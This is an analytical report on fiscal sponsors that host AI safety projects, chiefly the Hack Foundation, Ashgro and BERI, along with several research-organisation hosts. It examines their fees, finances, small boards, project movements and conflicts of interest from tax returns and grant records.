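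The Hack Foundation's revenue rose from $5.0 million in 2022 to $22.4 million in 2024. Sponsored projects brought in $16.1 million of the 2024 total. Hack Club now advertises more than 6,500 projects. On its 2024 return, the foundation counted only two of its four directors as independent and reported having no written conflict-of-interest policy. It did have audited accounts and an audit committee.

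The return also shows fees of $812,269 on $16.1 million of project revenue, which is 5 per cent rather than the advertised 7. Some projects may have negotiated a discount, or some of the money may have been exempt.

Hack Club now accepts new groups only if teenagers aged 13 to 18 lead and mainly run them, according to its *Who can apply for fiscal sponsorship?* An adult-led AI group could therefore no longer join as the two institutes did, and the directory's "no eligibility criteria" is out of date. Evidently not all existing adult-led projects had to leave, since the Meaning Alignment Institute was still using the foundation in the 2026 round.

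### Is a sponsor with no view on AI a freer home?

The argument for a general sponsor such as PPF, which has no AI strategy of its own, is that it has no reason to interfere in a project's work. A specialist may have researchers working on the same questions, opinions about what is worth publishing, and applications pending with the same few funders. Rethink Priorities, for example, was planning a new AI strategy team while it hosted several AI policy groups.

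The Hack Foundation is a good test of this because Hack Club explains its contract on public help pages. *What is the fiscal sponsorship agreement?* tells projects that "you keep full control of your organization" and can use their intellectual property without restriction. On its tax return, however, the foundation states that it "retains ultimate supervisory authority over its projects". Both statements can be true only if the foundation usually chooses not to use that authority. It cannot promise never to use it, for the tax reasons that apply to every sponsor.

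Hack Club's terms are stricter than the language of full control suggests. A project cannot have a second sponsor, and all its funds must run through HCB. If it leaves for another 501(c)(3), it takes its money and intellectual property with it. Otherwise, both stay with the Hack Foundation, although work from before the agreement is unaffected. Hack Club's *Contract FAQ* adds that intellectual property "will always follow the legal owners of your organization", but this gives projects little protection under Model A, where they are legally part of the Hack Foundation.

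Hack Club's explanation is that a 501(c)(3) must own anything developed with charitable donations. That seems too strict as a general rule, since Apollo's new company bought intellectual property from a nonprofit at an independent valuation during Apollo's conversion. But a hosted project could do the same only if the foundation agreed to sell, and the foundation's public guidance doesn't offer a sale.

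A general sponsor can also constrain a project for reasons unrelated to AI. SEE seeks progressive change, and Hack Club decided to concentrate on teenagers. A project leader who chose either sponsor for its neutrality on AI would still have to watch for changes in its priorities, which might be harder to predict than a disagreement about research.

The objection that general sponsors cannot judge a project's work is partly right. A competent bookkeeper can check that a grant for an opinion poll was spent on one. It is harder to tell whether the poll's questions were slanted, and harder still to tell whether a technical paper would help someone misuse a model. PPF's board would have to take the researchers' word for that or hire an expert. Funders often assess a project's quality before making a grant, but they do not employ its staff or approve what they publish afterwards. Under Model A,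 the sponsor employs the staff and is liable for work it may not understand.

The AI Policy Institute is a case where ordinary oversight matters more than expertise. Colson also runs the AI Policy Network (AIPN), which the institute describes as a separate advocacy and lobbying nonprofit. The network is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt organisation that can lobby far more freely than a charity but whose donors get no charitable deduction. In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, the network planned to spend about 20 per cent of the money on outside lobbying firms and mentioned that the institute provided "support for AIPN's efforts".

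The arrangement is common, and it is legal if the charity's money does not subsidise lobbying beyond what the law allows. The Hack Foundation reported no lobbying on its 2024 return, which is consistent with the network doing all the lobbying and paying for it. To confirm that, a sponsor would check how shared staff divide their hours, who pays the rent and who approves payments between two organisations with the same director. This requires clear rules on conflicts of interest but no knowledge of AI, and in 2024 the Hack Foundation had no written conflict-of-interest policy. Nothing suggests that the institute misused money, but for a project with this structure, the missing policy was a more practical weakness than the board's lack of AI expertise.

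## Ashgro, BERI and other sponsors within the AI safety field

Some sponsors work only in AI safety and neighbouring fields. Ashgro's main business is hosting AI safety projects. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) began by helping university research groups and now sponsors independent projects too. Several research organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, host a few projects alongside their own work. The people who run these sponsors usually know the field better than the directors of general sponsors. They also share funders, colleagues and sometimes research interests with the projects they are supposed to supervise.

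### Ashgro

Ashgro is a Delaware charity formed in 2022. It generally offers Model A sponsorship and employs the project lead, according to its *FAQs*. Its fee is typically 5 to 10 per cent of project revenue, depending on the project's size, staff numbers and complexity. A project with a $500,000 grant would keep between $450,000 and $475,000, more than it would at Rethink Priorities' starting rate.

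Ashgro looks for projects that are funded mainly by grants or donations and are temporary or too small to run their own charity. Its examples are an independent researcher who has won a grant and a new five-person policy group. Project leads can check their remaining funds on an online portal. According to an Ashgro job advertisement, staff review expenses for compliance, send invoices to the UK government, work out the tax on prize money and chase grants that have not arrived.

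Ashgro's revenue grew from about $80,000 in 2022 to $2.10 million in 2023 and $4.24 million in 2024, according to its tax returns as reproduced by Siviq. It spent $2.67 million in 2024. Most of the unspent revenue was reserved for projects, since $2.91 million of its $3.21 million in year-end net assets carried donor restrictions. Management costs were $351,838, or 8.4 per cent of that year's contributions, which fits the advertised fee range and suggests that fees could roughly cover Ashgro's own costs.

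Ashgro's 2024 return lists five employees on the American payroll and about 60 staff, agents and contractors abroad, mostly in Europe. Ashgro spent $1.13 million on programmes outside the United States, about 42 per cent of its total spending. So although Ashgro says it hires project leads as employees, many of the people working on its projects must have had another arrangement, such as a contract for services.

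### A board of three

Jason (JJ) Hepburn was Ashgro's president and chief executive in 2024. He worked full time and received $44,675. The other two directors, Anastasiia Gaidashenko (secretary) and Hunter Jay, were unpaid and each worked an average of one hour a week. Ashgro had amended its bylaws to fix the number of directors at three.

The job advertisement is undated but refers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list. It still lists JJ as chief executive and mentions a manager called Richard. The newest available record of the board is the 2024 return, which the IRS received on 13 January 2026, according to Grantable.

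Under Model A, these three people had final legal authority over every project, of which the return names 18. If the two outside directors, Gaidashenko and Jay, had spent all their reported time on those projects and none on Ashgro's own affairs, each project would have had less than six hours of their combined attention in the year. They could hardly have reviewed research plans or budgets in detail, and must have relied on Hepburn and the staff to tell them when something was wrong.

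A three-person board can meet easily and decide quickly, which helps when a project needs a contract signed. The two outside directors can outvote the chief executive, Hepburn, but only if they agree with each other. If one of them steps aside because of a conflict of interest, or resigns and hasn't yet been replaced, Hepburn and the other director are left, and neither can outvote the other.

Ashgro's board also had little money to fall back on, with $296,423 free of donor restrictions at the end of 2024. An employment dispute or a claim over a failed event could use up a good part of that. Ashgro reported only $2,406 in insurance costs, although it may have recorded some cover under other headings. BERI, which spent less than three times as much as Ashgro overall, reported $13,959. Nothing suggests that Ashgro has faced a serious claim. But a project that joins a Model A sponsor shares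 the sponsor's risks, so it could reasonably ask what the insurance covers and how many months the sponsor could operate if its largest projects left.

### Ashgro's projects from 2023 to 2026

The table combines the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list with Ashgro's 2024 return and the grants to Ashgro recorded in Grantable's *Ashgro Inc*. The 2024 row is the most complete because the return covers projects regardless of who funded them. A project missing from 2025 or 2026 may still have been at Ashgro with funding from other sources.

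| Year | Projects |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Timaeus, Orthogonal |
| 2024 | Apart Research, Timaeus, Orthogonal, AI Safety Camp, AISafety Info, Alignment Ecosystem Development, Catalyze Impact, Decode Research, Kairos, Cadenza Labs, Robert Miles's YouTube channel, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), Equiano, the Fund for AI Safety and several others |
| 2025 | AI Safety Camp, Alignment Ecosystem Development, Catalyze Impact, AFFINE, Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, Medronho, half of the Eisenstat Research Program |
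| 2026 | AI Safety Camp, AISafety Info, AISafety.com, Allelon, Gimbal |

Apart Research, which runs research hackathons and fellowships, was the largest project in 2024, spending $520,593. Timaeus spent $500,354, and Orthogonal, which works on alignment theory, spent $339,757. The remaining projects spent a total of $960,441. AISafety.com's grant was for Alignment Ecosystem Development, which Ashgro already hosted, so AISafety.com is not entirely new in 2026.

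Excluding matching pledges, the fund's recommendations through Ashgro fell from about $1.5 million in 2025 to $641,000 in 2026. Medronho accounted for $564,000 of the 2025 total and does not appear in the 2026 round. Other projects switched to a different receiving charity.

### Where Timaeus and AFFINE went

Timaeus studies how AI systems develop during training, using a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory. The fund recommended $455,000 for it in 2023 and $343,000 in 2024, both through Ashgro. In 2025 the money went instead to Timaeus's own corporation, Timaeus Research, Inc., as did $513,000 in 2026. Timaeus accounted for more than a fifth of Ashgro's project spending in 2024, so its departure probably reduced Ashgro's fees noticeably.

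The parting seems to have been friendly. On its undated home page, Ashgro quotes Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's executive director, praising its team as responsive and knowledgeable about nonprofit operations. The quotation is weak evidence because Ashgro chose it, but Timaeus's exit shows that a large project could leave.

AFFINE moved to another host instead of becoming independent. In 2025 Ashgro was the receiving charity for AFFINE's algorithm design work ($79,000) and technical research ($165,000). In 2026 the fund recommended $203,000 for the technical research through Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation, and had no entry for algorithm design.

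A project can use two hosts at once, as the Eisenstat Research Program did. In 2025 the fund split its $593,000 recommendation for the program equally between Ashgro and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2026 it recommended $500,000, all of it to the institute. The fund's list does not include reasons for these changes.

### The name "Sangro Inc."

A donor looking up Ashgro in 2026 may find it listed as Sangro Inc. Charity Navigator's *Sangro Inc* gives the same tax number as Ashgro's return (88-4232889) and the same city, and its mission statement still begins with Ashgro's name, so the two records describe one legal entity. Grantable's data, updated in September 2026, and the fund's 2026 list both still use "Ashgro".

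I found no public explanation for the second name. Ashgro may have changed its legal name, or the underlying data may contain an error. Until Ashgro or an official filing clarifies this, donors should check the tax number and ask Ashgro which name to put on a grant agreement.

### BERI and its leaders

Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath ran it from 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Elizabeth Cooper later took over as executive director. The 2024 return, also reproduced by Siviq, lists both Bernath and Cooper as executive director, probably because Cooper took over during the period it covers. Critch was board chair and president, and Charles Jess Riedel was treasurer. Like Ashgro, BERI had three voting directors. The third was apparently Bernath, who was also secretary.

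Cooper is looking for a successor. An undated advertisement from BERI seeks a deputy director who could run the charity within one to two years. The deputy would manage project budgets and sponsorship agreements and report to the board every quarter. Cooper wrote on the EA Forum that the job covers what would be "five or six roles at a larger organization". She also reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. A small team keeps costs down, but losing one or two people could disrupt many projects at once.

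### University groups and sponsored projects

BERI helps university groups without becoming their fiscal sponsor. These groups belong to universities, which can receive charitable grants themselves. But university hiring and purchasing can be slow, so BERI pays for contractors, travel or equipment from its own funds. In 2024 it provided these services free to groups at Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, UMass Amherst, Stanford and Princeton. More recently it advertised for an assistant whom it would employ for ten hours a week to support Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory.

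Sponsored projects need more from BERI because they may not be part of any other legal entity. The largest in 2024 was MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. BERI spent $3.2 million on it, compared with $3.9 million on all the university collaborations. The $3.2 million included a $1.5 million grant to MATS Research Inc, the programme's own corporation, which looks like part of a spin-out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money for MATS through BERI in 2023 and directly to the new corporation in 2024.

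In the fund's 2026 round, BERI was the receiving charity for both kinds of work:

| Project | Recommended | Possible matching | BERI's apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $1,395,000 | $206,000 | Sponsor |
| GreenEarth | $378,000 | $82,000 | Sponsor |
| Conflict Superintelligence Institute | $186,000 | $39,000 | Sponsor |
| ILINA Program | $121,000 | $459,000 | Sponsor |
| University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory | $329,000 | – | Support for a university group |
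| Collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | $57,000 | – | Support for a university group |

The last column is an inference from the projects' names and BERI's description of its work. The payee alone is not enough to tell the two roles apart. For the Chicago laboratory, the fund directed its 2023 grant to the university and its 2026 grant to BERI, although the laboratory remained part of the university.

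Oxford China Policy Lab has stayed with BERI as it has grown, for longer than many growing projects stay with a sponsor. The fund first recommended money for the lab through BERI in 2022, in the amount of $10,000. In 2026, it recommended more than twice as much for the lab as the $549,000 it recommended for BERI itself.

BERI's 2024 return reports $673,250 in income from "program services" but doesn't show how much of it came from sponsorship fees. Because BERI's university services are free, dividing that income by its total spending would give a misleading fee rate.

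### Research organisations and support charities as hosts

The organisations below run their own programmes and also receive money for other projects. The amounts are the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendations and exclude matching pledges.

| Host | Its own work | Projects in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | AI safety and governance research | Modeling Cooperation, $108,000 |
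| Anti Entropy | Operational support for nonprofits | Dovetail, $1,019,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research and public work on AI risk | Eisenstat Research Program, $500,000; AI Impacts, $351,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | The discussion site LessWrong | Missing Measures, $276,000; GD Research, $100,000 |
| Principles of Intelligence | Research fellowships | AFFINE, $203,000; The Alignment Journal, $170,000 |
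| Epistea | Research support, based in Czechia | Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, $1,352,000; Simplex, $647,000 |

Convergence Analysis advertises fiscal sponsorship for charitable work on AI safety, AI governance or existential risk. It lists Jonas Müller with Modeling Cooperation and Aman Patel with an earlier project, Technologies for Pandemic Defense. It asks applicants who is funding them, so it appears to expect projects to have funding already or a likely source of it.

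Anti Entropy runs a more structured programme, SparkWell, meant to turn a project into an independent organisation within 6 to 24 months. When SparkWell launched, Jeffrey Poche oversaw both the programme and Anti Entropy as a whole, and Andrew Leeke managed the programme day to day. The fee was 7 per cent. At that rate, the fee on Dovetail's 2026 recommendation would be about $71,000.

Epistea uses two entities. Epistea US was the payee for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, and Epistea, z.s., the Czech association, was the payee for Simplex. A project considering Epistea would need to know which entity would hold its money, because the American rules on public charities and tax-deductible gifts do not apply in the same way to a Czech association.

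Some of these hosts once had sponsors of their own. Principles of Intelligence, then called PIBBSS, received its 2023 recommendation through Epistea. By 2025 it was its own receiving charity, and by 2026 it was hosting others. The Center for Applied Rationality hosted Lightcone until 2024. Leaders who have been through sponsorship know what a project needs from a host, and they tend to be close to the people who apply to them.

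### Conflicts of interest between host and project

The most common conflict concerns money. A host may see its project's budget and funding plans while applying to the same donors for itself. In 2026 the fund recommended support for BERI, Lightcone, Convergence Analysis and Principles of Intelligence, including $3.19 million for Lightcone itself, as well as for projects they host. The host's fee reduces this conflict because the host also earns money from its project's grants, but a host with a small fee could still gain more from a dollar awarded to its own work.

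Public records often don't show how far hosts depend on the same donors. Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave Ashgro $1.2 million in 2023–2024, more than any other recorded funder. It also gave BERI $12.9 million of the $19.6 million it received in grants from 2020 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The foundation holds donor-advised funds for many people, so the money could have come from one donor or from several unconnected ones.

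Ashgro has less reason to compete with its projects for grants because it relies mainly on fees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended nothing for Ashgro's own general support from 2023 to 2026. But a sponsor that depends on fees from a few large projects has a financial reason to overlook their doubtful expenses or make it hard for them to leave. Apart and Timaeus together accounted for 44 per cent of Ashgro's project spending in 2024.

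Ashgro also hosts The Fund for AI Safety, which plans to raise donations and distribute them to projects. The fund's donation page still described it as "coming soon", and there is no evidence that it has funded Ashgro's other projects. If it did, Ashgro would be legally responsible for both the grantmaker and the recipients, and could earn fees from both. Outside applicants for the same money would reasonably want to know who made the decisions.

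Shared staff are easier to document. BERI's founder, Critch, worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which BERI supported. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $898,000 for his work there and $498,000, from two donors, for BERI's collaboration with the centre. Cooper had a smaller overlap: she was a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) from March 2024 to February 2025 while she was BERI's deputy director, according to CSER's *Elizabeth Cooper*, and was to help CSER's managers with fundraising. BERI had supported CSER in the past and was still working with Cambridge groups in 2024. Both relationships were public and neither is evidence of wrongdoing, but they do mean that someone without ties to the university group should have approved BERI's spending on it.

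A shared research agenda can bias decisions even when no money is at stake. Principles of Intelligence hosts The Alignment Journal and also supports researchers who might submit papers to it. An editor who rejected one of those papers would disappoint colleagues at the organisation that handles the journal's money. A research host might also favour its own theories when choosing projects, or discourage competing work.

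### Does shared expertise make oversight better?

Defenders of specialist hosts can reply that these connections make supervision possible. Someone who works on alignment can tell whether a computing bill is plausible, knows which experiments carry a risk of misuse and may hear early that a project is in trouble. The field is so small that any expert a general sponsor brought in would probably have connections too.

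This is a good argument for research hosts such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is weaker for Ashgro, despite its specialism, because most of the supervision its job advertisement describes is administrative. The advertisement lists knowledge of AI safety as "nice to have", along with a legal or financial background.

The hosts with the most research expertise are also the most likely to have a stake in a project's conclusions. Expertise helps a host spot a bad experiment, but not decide whether to compete with its project for a grant, investigate a friend or let a project leave when it pays a large fee. Those decisions need someone with no stake in the result, even if that person knows little about AI. A sensible host would have specialists advise on research and unconnected directors decide on money, complaints and exits. A host with only three directors may have to bring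 in someone from outside.

### Documented safeguards

In 2024, Ashgro and BERI both reported written conflict-of-interest policies, yearly disclosure of interests, independent audits and audit committees. Each counted two of its three directors as independent. But the tax definition of independence mainly concerns pay and financial dealings, so a director can meet it while being a project leader's close colleague or former collaborator.

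Ashgro reported that it had set its chief executive's pay through a process that includes independent approval and comparison with similar jobs. BERI reported that it had not. BERI publishes more about itself, however. Its *Transparency* links to its bylaws, conflict policy, audited accounts and annual reports, and lists donors who have agreed to be named. Ashgro directs readers to GuideStar, a charity database, for its tax returns and asks them to contact it for other documents.

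These records show that the policies exist, but they include no case in which a director stepped aside from a decision about a project. BERI's advertisement for a deputy lists conflicts, self-dealing and nonprofit accounting among the subjects the new person could learn on the job. BERI lets people complain anonymously about harassment and discrimination to John Ford, a professional mediator who is not on its staff. Its page describes no equivalent channel for a project leader who has a dispute with BERI about money.
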